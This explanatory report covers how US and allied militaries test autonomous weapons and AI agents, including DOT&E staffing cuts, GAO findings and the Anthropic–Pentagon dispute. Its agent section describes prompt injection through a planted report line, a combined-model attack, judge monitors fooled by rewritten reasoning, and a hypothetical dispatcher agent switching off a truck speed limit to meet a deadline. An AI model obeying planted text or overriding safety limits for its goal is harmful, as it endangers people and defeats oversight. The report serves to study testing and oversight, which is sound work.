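If the army mounted a gun on the truck, the army's duties under the directive would depend on whether the weapon or an operator selected the targets. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

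| What the army adds to the truck | Class under the directive | Must the army test it? | Must senior officials approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not covered | Yes, under other rules | No |
| A gun that fires at a target the soldier has chosen | Semi-autonomous | Yes | No |
| A gun that shoots down drones attacking the truck on operations, unless the soldier stops it | Autonomous, with operator supervision | Yes | No |
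| A gun that chooses which people to shoot | Autonomous | Yes | Yes, twice |

The directive bans none of these. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that the phrase has no agreed meaning. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates.

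### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through verification, validation, developmental testing and operational testing. The tests must be realistic, include an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. If engineers change a weapon after its first operational tests, testers must check that its critical safety features still work. These requirements apply no matter how the army buys the weapon.

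The directive requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon is robust enough to keep failures rare and limited, but it sets no pass mark. It defines keeping failures rare and limited as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels, not as avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. Someone still has to decide what level is acceptable. If the limit were one wrong target in 1,000 engagements, testers would need about 3,000 engagements without an error to show with 95 per cent confidence that the weapon met it. No army is likely to stage that many with live weapons, so most of the confidence would have to come from simulation.

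Weapons like the gun that selects people as targets also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. Before development, the officials check the design and the test plans. They confirm, for example, that the weapon will break off an attack or request operator input if it cannot finish within the intended time and area. Before fielding, they check that testers have assessed the weapon's reliability in realistic conditions, that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and that someone will monitor it in use.

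The exemptions from senior review are broad. They include weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people. A new weapon like the Patriot would probably qualify. The exemption makes sense for a weapon that has seconds to stop a missile, but the Patriots that killed three allied airmen in 2003 were doing much the same job. An exempt weapon must still pass its tests, but the three officials do not have to review the results.

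The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, but this waiver does not cover the directive's testing requirements.

### Where the classes blur

A weapon's class depends partly on how the army intends to use it. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack alone, although an operator makes the final decision. Anduril could change the operator's role with a software update, or the army could do so with an order. Under the directive, commanders must not use a weapon outside its approved class, but the tests may have covered only the approved use.

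The term "specific groups of targets" is also vague. Suppose an operator sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks, and the tanks scatter in the 20 minutes before the drones arrive. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for tanks one by one. Testers need an answer before they can score the result, because hitting a lone tank could be either a success or an unauthorised attack.

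An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The directive doesn't define "substantially", so retraining a network on a few hundred new pictures might count as routine maintenance, even though it could change how the weapon responds to every image.

The Pentagon may soon revise Directive 3000.09. On 8 June, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that the president had told the armed forces to adopt AI faster. According to Just Security, the presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. That period ended in early September, but the 2023 text still seems to be the latest public version.

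### Four kinds of dataset

The unarmed truck would fall under another American document, the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). It covers military systems that use AI or act autonomously, whether or not they are armed. It is written mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples, as the truck's people-detector does. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train AI agents that have flown the X-62A.

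The manual distinguishes four datasets:

| Dataset | Purpose | Do the developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | To train the network | Yes |
| Validation | To check how well it is learning and adjust the training settings | Yes |
| Test | To measure what the finished network can and cannot do | Yes, they share it with the testers |
| Independent test | To judge how it would perform in military use | No |

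The independent set must share no examples with the other three. It must represent real operations and include unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs. For the truck, the army could photograph its own mechanics at several depots, in rain capes and kneeling, and withhold the pictures from the vehicle company.

Withholding the pictures matters even if the developer is honest. Suppose the developer trains 20 versions of its network, each of which would detect 90 per cent of people at the depot. It tests them all on the same 200 shared images and submits the one with the best score. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best score will average about 94 per cent through luck alone. On images not used to choose it, the same network would average 90 per cent.

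Withheld images gradually lose this advantage because the company learns a little about the set each time it submits a new version and the testers report a score. The manual requires the independent set to grow over time, mainly to cover more conditions, but new images would also help with this problem.

Testers must also examine the whole system, including its users. They must find out whether the soldier in the control room can predict what the truck will do, and can notice and react when it does something unexpected. Tests against enemy action must include attempts to fool the network or corrupt its data. After fielding, testers are supposed to support monitoring that detects when conditions have drifted away from the training data, and to help ensure that the software can be returned to an earlier version. Testers are entitled to the training data and the model's technical details if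 the army secured the rights to them in its contract.

### Britain and NATO

In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a single set of rules for all its military AI. It covers everything from office software to weapons, so it would apply to the truck with or without a gun. It requires teams to manage ethical risks as well as safety throughout a system's life, with stricter controls where the risks are greater. Each major defence organisation must also appoint a senior officer to be responsible for its AI.

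The British rules probably make it harder for a system to avoid scrutiny by falling into the wrong category. The American rules are more specific about how to test. The United States also has an independent test office, whose director reports to both Congress and the defence secretary, and Britain has no close equivalent.

NATO has agreed principles for using AI responsibly, including that it should be reliable and that people should be able to switch it off. NATO leaves its members to test their own weapons, so a truck that passed one army's tests could still fail another's.

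### The cuts to the American test office

The army, navy and air force run their own tests, and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which is outside those services, checks their testing. For programmes on its oversight list, DOT&E approves the test plans and assesses the results independently.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support within seven days. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, which summarises a GAO report of June 2026, reports that the office had 45 posts by September 2025.

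The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Even so, the cuts left nearly four programmes for each authorised civilian post, up from about two, and fewer contractors to help. GAO acknowledges that the changes streamlined some processes, but found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Staff pointed to gaps in electronic warfare expertise, which covers jamming and deceiving sensors. Those gaps matter for autonomous systems because a jammed drone may have to act without its operator. The office also closed its directorate for emerging technologies.

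The oversight list shrank by 92 programmes for several reasons. Some programmes had completed their testing, the Pentagon had cancelled some, and others had merged. DOT&E decided that some no longer needed its oversight. The fall therefore doesn't show how many weapons escaped testing, and without a count for each reason, it is impossible to tell how much useful scrutiny was lost. The total also doesn't show how many of the programmes used AI.

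The low number of fast-moving programmes on the list is more troubling. The Pentagon's middle tier of acquisition is a purchasing route that gets equipment into use sooner by skipping some of the usual steps. As of February 2026, the list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on that route, although DOT&E had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of them. DOT&E staff warned that the services could use rapid routes to avoid testing that the law requires.

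If the army bought an armed version of the truck this way, Directive 3000.09 would still require it to test the gun. But if the truck were not on the list, the army would not need DOT&E to approve its test plan. The army would decide how many test runs to do in the rain, and its own testers would report the results to commanders who might want the truck quickly.

GAO concluded that the cuts make it more likely that weapons will reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". Defense News stresses that this is a risk, and that GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with an undetected problem. That is only mildly reassuring, because the office's job is to find such problems, and with fewer people looking, it would probably report fewer faults even if there were just as many.

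GAO made no formal recommendations, but it suggested that Congress consider whether to put middle-tier programmes explicitly within DOT&E's legal authority, and whether the office needs its own store of test data instead of a contractor-run system. Congress had ordered the office to report within 60 days of a 2026 spending law on how the cuts had affected its testing work, but the office had not done so as of May 2026.

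### A survey of ten AI projects

For another report, GAO asked officials in ten parts of the department in the summer of 2025 about one of their own AI projects each. The projects included tools for recognising targets and processing surveillance. The questions concerned the department's "Responsible AI" tenets, six non-binding guidelines from a 2021 memo that call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things.

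NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) give the main results:

- All ten had taken at least one step towards proper oversight.
- Six had identified risks in using the system on operations, and four had not.
- Four said that none of the project's requirements matched the tenets.
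- Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know.

In the second result, the six officials who had found risks may be running better projects than the four who had not, because every new system carries some risk. The four systems in the third result may still have been tested, because a project could have strict test requirements that nobody had linked to the tenets. Some of the projects were also at an early stage.

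The uncertainty about monitoring is harder to excuse. Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so if any of the three projects is such a weapon, the official in charge should know who will do the monitoring. But GAO asked too few people to show how common the problem is. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the department had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. Even if GAO had picked its ten projects at random, a result of three in ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent.

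The department has few people to help. Its Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials doubted it would fill the rest while it was being restructured. A council meant to settle problems across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The department agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing problem, but GAO told NPR that it had done neither by 22 October.

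### The push for speed

Since then, the policy has been to move faster. According to GAO, Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy called for a wartime footing and an "AI first" force, and set new timelines for development. The strategy also provides for a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, including testing requirements.

The board could matter a great deal, because the directive and the manual are both department policies. The board cannot waive Congress's requirement that major weapons undergo operational testing before full-rate production. But the rule that testers must withhold a dataset from the developers comes from the manual, so in principle the board could set it aside.

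Other changes follow the same pattern. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) described a memo meant to reform the lengthy approval process for counter-drone weapons. In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on preparations for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

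In November 2025 Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the Pentagon should accept more failures in buying equipment so that troops face less danger in battle. In January 2026 he argued that the dangers of moving too slowly on military AI outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

### When is delay worse than a fault?

There is a good case for fielding systems quickly, because soldiers may die while they wait for new technology. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the department still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget.

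In an invented example, an army at war loses 12 drivers a year on a supply route, and driverless trucks would prevent all those deaths. There is a 10 per cent chance that the trucks have a hidden fault that would kill 20 people before anyone grounded the fleet. Six more months of testing would have an 80 per cent chance of finding the fault if it exists. The tests would save 1.6 lives on average (0.1 × 0.8 × 20), but six drivers would die during the delay, so the army should send the trucks now.

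A rule that suits wartime can be a bad one for a peacetime depot at home. If the army loses one driver every five years, a six-month delay leads to 0.1 deaths on average, while the same tests still save 1.6 lives.

The wartime answer also depends on the 10 per cent chance of a fault. If the chance were 50 per cent, the tests would save eight lives and be worth the delay. A company or programme office that wants to deliver the trucks has a reason to estimate the chance low, which is a strong argument for independent testers, even in a war. The armed forces also need to run some early tests to find out whether it is safe to skip the rest. The calculation also treats all deaths alike, although the soldiers accepted some danger when they joined the army and a child beside the road did not.

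Advocates of speed can also argue that testing uncrewed machines puts fewer people at risk. The YFQ-42A drone that crashed in April 2026 had no pilot aboard. Reuters reported in August 2025 that two drone boats, also with nobody aboard, had collided during a US Navy test off California in July. One stalled unexpectedly, and while officials tried to fix the software, the other struck it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. But there are often people near the machines being tested. In a separate test some weeks before the collision, a support boat was towing a drone boat when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical treatment.

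People familiar with the tests blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. Tests of each part alone could easily have missed the communication problem. Tests exist to find such faults before a boat is carrying explosives near a friendly ship, so the accidents are not evidence that testing failed. But they show that testers should treat an uncrewed vehicle under tow as something that might start moving.

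The argument that real use produces data is the most persuasive for learned components. A month of deliveries in a war zone could reveal more about how the truck handles mud, smoke and frightened people than a year on a test track. But the army learns from those deliveries only if someone records what the truck did and checks whether it was right. Without that monitoring, an army that skipped tests because it expected to learn in the field has no evidence from either. Three of the ten officials in GAO's survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system.

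Independent testing also has limits, because finding a problem helps only if someone has the authority and time to act on it. Tests had exposed the Patriot's misclassifications before 2003, but that did not prevent the shootdowns.

### Testing faster instead of testing less

Speed and testing conflict less if testers start early. GAO studied companies that bring complex products to market quickly, and in December 2025 compared their practices with the Pentagon's policies. The companies involve testers from the start, test repeatedly as the design changes, and ask users for feedback throughout. They also use digital twins, which are virtual copies of a product updated with data from the real one, and digital threads, which link the product's design and test records.

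Suppose the truck's developer worked this way. The army's testers would read the specification before anyone trained the network, and one of them might ask why it mentioned only standing adults. Every few weeks the developer would run a new version through the same simulated depot, and soldiers would try it on a closed lane. They would discover that the truck missed the mechanics while collecting more pictures could still fix the problem. If the testers first saw the truck at the end, the same discovery could delay it by months, and people might blame the test.

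The army could also release the truck in stages. It could start on the fenced lane at night, when nobody is working there, and move to busier hours as the evidence grew. In the wartime example, it could send the trucks first along the stretches where drivers were dying and few civilians lived, while it continued testing them for use in the villages.

According to GAO, the Pentagon's policies for urgent needs and for software already included some of these practices, but its policies for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, largely did not. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the department fully agreed with seven. The Navy rejected a recommendation that its testers set up a formal process for getting user feedback, and said it would instead recommend inviting fleet representatives to planning groups.

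All 13 were still open in March 2026. The department expected to revise its central testing policies by the end of that year, and the Army expected to finish its own by the end of 2027. New purchasing policies that give testers an early say were due by January 2028, two years after the strategy that called for a wartime pace.

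## Can systems built on language-model agents be assured in the same way?

The Pentagon's wartime pace applies above all to large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text. An agent is a language model combined with software that lets it pursue a task over many steps.

Suppose the battalion installs an agent to dispatch its supply trucks. A sergeant tells it to get ammunition to the gate by noon. Without being told which steps to take, the agent looks up the stock, reads the weather forecast, asks a second agent to plan the loads, books two trucks and sends them out.

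The truck's people-detector turns one image into one answer, so testers can show it thousands of labelled images and count the mistakes. The dispatcher produces a chain of actions, and a small difference early on can lead to a different plan. It calls tools, which are other programs that fetch information or do things such as book a truck, and it chooses which reports to read, so testers don't fully control its inputs. It also keeps notes, so by Friday its memory includes things that weren't there on Monday. When it delegates work to a second agent, it gives that agent instructions that no tester has seen.

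### Fifty steps at 99 per cent

If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, its chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5 per cent. Longer tasks need far more reliable steps:

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% |

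Real errors are not independent, because each step starts from the result of the last. If the dispatcher misreads a stock record, it may then load the wrong pallets and send the wrong message to the gate. With an average error rate of 1 per cent at every step, the share of 50-step runs without an error can range from 50 per cent, if no run contains more than one error, to 99 per cent, if one run in a hundred is wrong at every step and the rest are perfect. Because the success rate of the steps doesn't determine how often the whole task will succeed, testers have to run the whole task.

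An error does not always make a run fail either. If the dispatcher tries to book a truck that is in the workshop, the booking program rejects the request and the agent can pick another truck. An agent that repaired nine errors in ten this way would leave a lasting error in only one step in 1,000. If lasting errors were independent, 95.1 per cent of its 50-step runs would have none. But the agent can't repair every error. Once a truck has delivered the wrong ammunition to a unit under attack, it may be too late to send another.

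An agent can also get a good result by taking a dangerous step. The dispatcher might switch off the trucks' wet-weather speed limit to get the ammunition to the gate by noon, and a tester who checked only the delivery time would pass it.

### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

The most thorough study of this problem in a military setting is by Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed a dozen specialists. They then worked out what each practice takes for granted about the system under test, and compared that with how agents behave. They found eight assumptions in four groups, all of which agents weaken. The examples in the last column apply them to the dispatcher:

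| Group | What established tests assume | How the dispatcher could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two changes to the timetable look alike, but one leaves a unit without ammunition |
| | Testers can specify the inputs in advance | It chooses which reports to read |
| | The connected tools and systems are fixed | Someone connects it to another depot's trucks |
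| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | The same request produces different plans |
| | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its notes change daily, although the software does not |
| | The goal stays fixed | It begins to put punctuality ahead of safe loading |
| Composability | Parts behave in the whole system as they did alone | The load plan and the route plan are each sound but assume different trucks |
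| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to step in | It sends orders faster than the sergeant can read them |

Some of these assumptions were already doubtful for the truck, because its developer may retrain its network. The input problem is much worse for an agent, because a language model may treat text in its input as an instruction. An enemy might be able to redirect the trucks by planting the sentence "send all fuel to the north gate" in a routine report, which would still pass any check of its format.

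Testing agents separately may not reveal how they behave together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker got unsafe output less than 3 per cent of the time using either of two language models alone, but 43 per cent of the time by combining them. The experiment involved a deliberate attack, not a military planning system, but it shows that models that pass a safety test individually can fail it in combination.

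Richard and colleagues inferred most of these weaknesses from descriptions of agents and tests, and ran no trials. They also had no access to classified programmes, which may have solved some of the problems. The study therefore gives good reasons to doubt that test results will carry over to service, but it can't show how often they won't.

### A guess that becomes a fact at sea

In one of the study's scenarios, an agent maintains a shared picture of the ships and aircraft around a group of warships. It combines reports from radars, aircraft, submarines and allies, and selects which source to consult next. It retains this information, so an officer coming on watch starts with an up-to-date picture.

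Suppose testers start the agent with an empty memory, run 200 four-hour exercises and pass it because it identifies 98 per cent of ships correctly. On its first night at sea, it infers from a vessel's low speed that it is a fishing boat, and saves that conclusion in its memory. The officer on the next watch sees "fishing boat", with nothing to show that this was a guess. The radar then loses the vessel and finds it again, and the agent uses its own note to identify it. By the third day, two days of records seem to confirm the identification, although they are all based on the agent's original guess.

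Nobody has changed the software, so under normal practice nothing triggers a retest. The navy could restore the tested condition by wiping the agent's memory at every change of watch, but it bought the agent to carry information between watches. Longer exercises would help if the testers compared the agent's picture of the situation with the actual situation on the third day as well as the first.

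### Ten narrower claims

An assurance case needs an argument that links its evidence to its claims, and Richard and colleagues think this link is where the case for an agent usually breaks. They conclude that public testing methods can't support a broad claim about how a whole system of agents will behave. They propose ten narrower claims that better methods might be able to support:

1. People trust the agent only for a stated role and context.
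2. Testers can recognise an unsafe plan even when its result looks acceptable.
3. Software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before the agent takes them.
4. Testers can tell a change in behaviour from ordinary variation between runs.
5. They can trace the change to its cause and judge whether it was a sensible adaptation.
6. Corrections reach everything in memory that matters to the decision, in time to be useful.
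7. Testers have re-established their confidence in the separate agents for the group as a whole.
8. They can observe what the agents pass to one another.
9. They can trace a failure to its origin and describe how errors spread.
10. They can detect abilities or goals that emerge only in the group.

The third claim is the most familiar, because such a check works much like the truck's braking monitor. Checking the second requires reading long records of what the agent did. Another language model could do this, but in the first benchmark to test such judges against expert answers, none did well on every type of task. In another study, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues consider these judges better suited to finding runs that deserve a closer look than to certifying a system.

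The claims about groups of agents seem the hardest to establish. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the normal variation between runs, so a tester could not be sure that the design had made any difference.

None of the ten claims covers whether a person can supervise the system. Richard and colleagues left that unassessed, partly because assessing it requires experiments with people, which were outside the methods they reviewed. They also point out that nobody can judge whether an operator relies on an agent appropriately until the agent's performance has been measured. This is a large omission, since military promises about agents depend heavily on human oversight, and automation bias can make that oversight worthless.

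### New models within 30 days

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) excludes language models, other generative AI and reinforcement learning from its operational-testing rules until test procedures for them "mature". The exclusion is reasonable because the rules were written for networks that learn from labelled examples, but it leaves testers of agents without an equivalent set of procedures. The Pentagon's AI office does publish other guidance.

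Procurement rules have similar gaps. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced a hypothetical AI programme through the Pentagon's process for buying software. They found weak or missing guidance on when to retrain a model, how to trace its origins and what to do when its performance drifts. Supplementary documents filled some of the gaps, but each programme office had to interpret those documents for itself.

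The January 2026 strategy from the Department of War (2026) calls for the armed forces to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. It makes this a "primary procurement criterion" and lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". Officials must also judge AI projects partly by how much people use them, but heavy use would not be evidence that soldiers should rely on a model.

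If a simulated day of dispatching takes an hour, testers with 100 copies of the agent could complete 72,000 runs in thirty days. If none failed, they could rule out a failure rate above about one in 24,000 at 95 per cent confidence, for the situations simulated. But someone has to decide whether each run was acceptable. If that takes 20 minutes, five experts working 160 hours each could check only 2,400 runs, which, again with no failures, would rule out failure rates above about one in 800, and they would have to repeat the work for the next model.

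Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that this haste could defeat its own purpose, because operators will avoid a model if nobody has worked out how it fails. They report that in May the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance one of its four pillars but, by their account, did not assign the work to an office or direct money to it.

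### Agent Network

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a programme that uses AI agents for battle management and targeting. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Pentagon's AI office leads the programme with three regional commands, using technology from Palantir and Lumbra.

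The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but did not say who would do the testing or what performance would count as a pass. It said that the agents do not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) noted continuing concerns about the power of such agents and how to govern them.

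A commander who makes every decision may still depend on the information the agents select. If the agents miss a report that families have moved into a building, the commander may approve a strike on it without knowing there was anything to check. A fast pace makes this worse, because an officer who needs five minutes to check an option and receives one every minute can check only a fifth of them. According to Oliverio, Mysyshyn, the Ukrainian researcher, told the congressional commission in September that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation.

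Testers should therefore measure both how good the options are and how often commanders catch a bad one at the speed the agents produce them. The department has disclosed little about the work's progress. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that it had missed its July deadline for initial demonstrations of its priority AI projects and had not commented on their status.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

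American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

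Anthropic defended the limit on weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons might one day become critical to national defence, and that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. In an email to a senior official, he said the proposed limits "arise from our understanding of how these particular models behave". His case against mass surveillance rested more on democratic values and on his view that the law had not kept up with AI.

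The Pentagon's case was about who had authority over military use of the models. The January strategy requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". According to an Anthropic official's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth told Amodei at a meeting on 24 February that the company's concerns were "understandable", but that the department had other suppliers who had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over it. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. It refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk.

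The courts have disagreed about whether that was legal. On 27 August the district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only reason specific to Anthropic was that it did not trust the company. On 25 September a federal appeals court, ruling two to one under a different law, upheld the department's exclusion of Claude. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026), and the case was still open in November.

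Anthropic saw Claude's unpredictability as a reason to keep it away from weapons. During the appeal hearing, one of the judges who later ruled for the Pentagon treated the same unpredictability as a reason for the government to worry about Claude: "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

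Neither ruling settles whether Claude could control a weapon reliably, which testers would have to determine. Amodei's statement gave no error rates. It described the models of February 2026, so newer models need new evidence. Other suppliers had raised no concerns, but that is not evidence that their models were any better.

The Pentagon has the stronger argument about authority, because a government that answers to voters and the law should decide which military risks to accept. To decide well, it needs suppliers to tell it where their models fail, and a company that expects to be punished for raising doubts has a reason to keep quiet. The contractual limits were also weak protection, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude. They would have worked only as long as the department chose to respect them.

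### Would the proposed remedies work?

Narrow limits on the mission are probably the most dependable remedy if software enforces them. If the dispatcher has no access to the trucks' speed settings, it cannot switch off the wet-weather limit. A written instruction to leave the settings alone is weaker, because the model might misread it or follow a planted instruction instead.

Permissions cannot prevent every bad decision, though. In another of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, an agent that assigns military units proposes two moves. One shifts a maintenance unit between support areas. The other withdraws the unit screening the main attacking force, an hour before the attack. Both moves reassign a single unit, so a rule would have to consider the battle plan to tell them apart.

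Testers can measure how much an agent's behaviour varies by giving it the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory. Detecting a change in the failure rate can take more runs than they might expect. If the dispatcher fails 5 times in 100 runs before delivery and 9 times in 100 a month later, the difference could easily be chance. If it fails 50 times in 1,000 runs and then 90 times in 1,000, it has almost certainly got worse. Even after 1,000 runs of one task, testers know little about how the agent would handle a different one.

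Monitoring in service can catch changes that happen after approval. One method is to give a frozen copy of the approved agent a sample of the same live tasks and compare its plans with those of the agent in use. If the plans differ by more than the usual variation, engineers can look for the cause by changing one item in the agent's memory at a time and rerunning the task. The reference needs to stay fixed because a monitor that keeps updating its baseline may adjust to a slow decline and never raise an alarm.

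Both methods are most useful if the approval can end. Richard and colleagues suggest giving test evidence an expiry condition and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The battalion's approval of the dispatcher might lapse after 90 days, or sooner if someone connects a new tool, adds another agent or replaces the model. Aviation and nuclear power already have ways to reopen approvals, but nobody yet knows how much an agent's behaviour should have to change before its approval is reopened.

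Approvals that expire would be hard to reconcile with a new model every month. If testing took three weeks, the battalion would have to keep using the old model during that time, and the January strategy objects to models that are even months old. The older, tested model still seems the better choice for any task where a mistake could kill someone.

An expiry date on an approval also has little effect if people can't work without the system. If the battalion's soldiers have forgotten how to plan deliveries themselves, their commander will renew the dispatcher's approval regardless of the test results. The soldiers should practise running the depot without the dispatcher.
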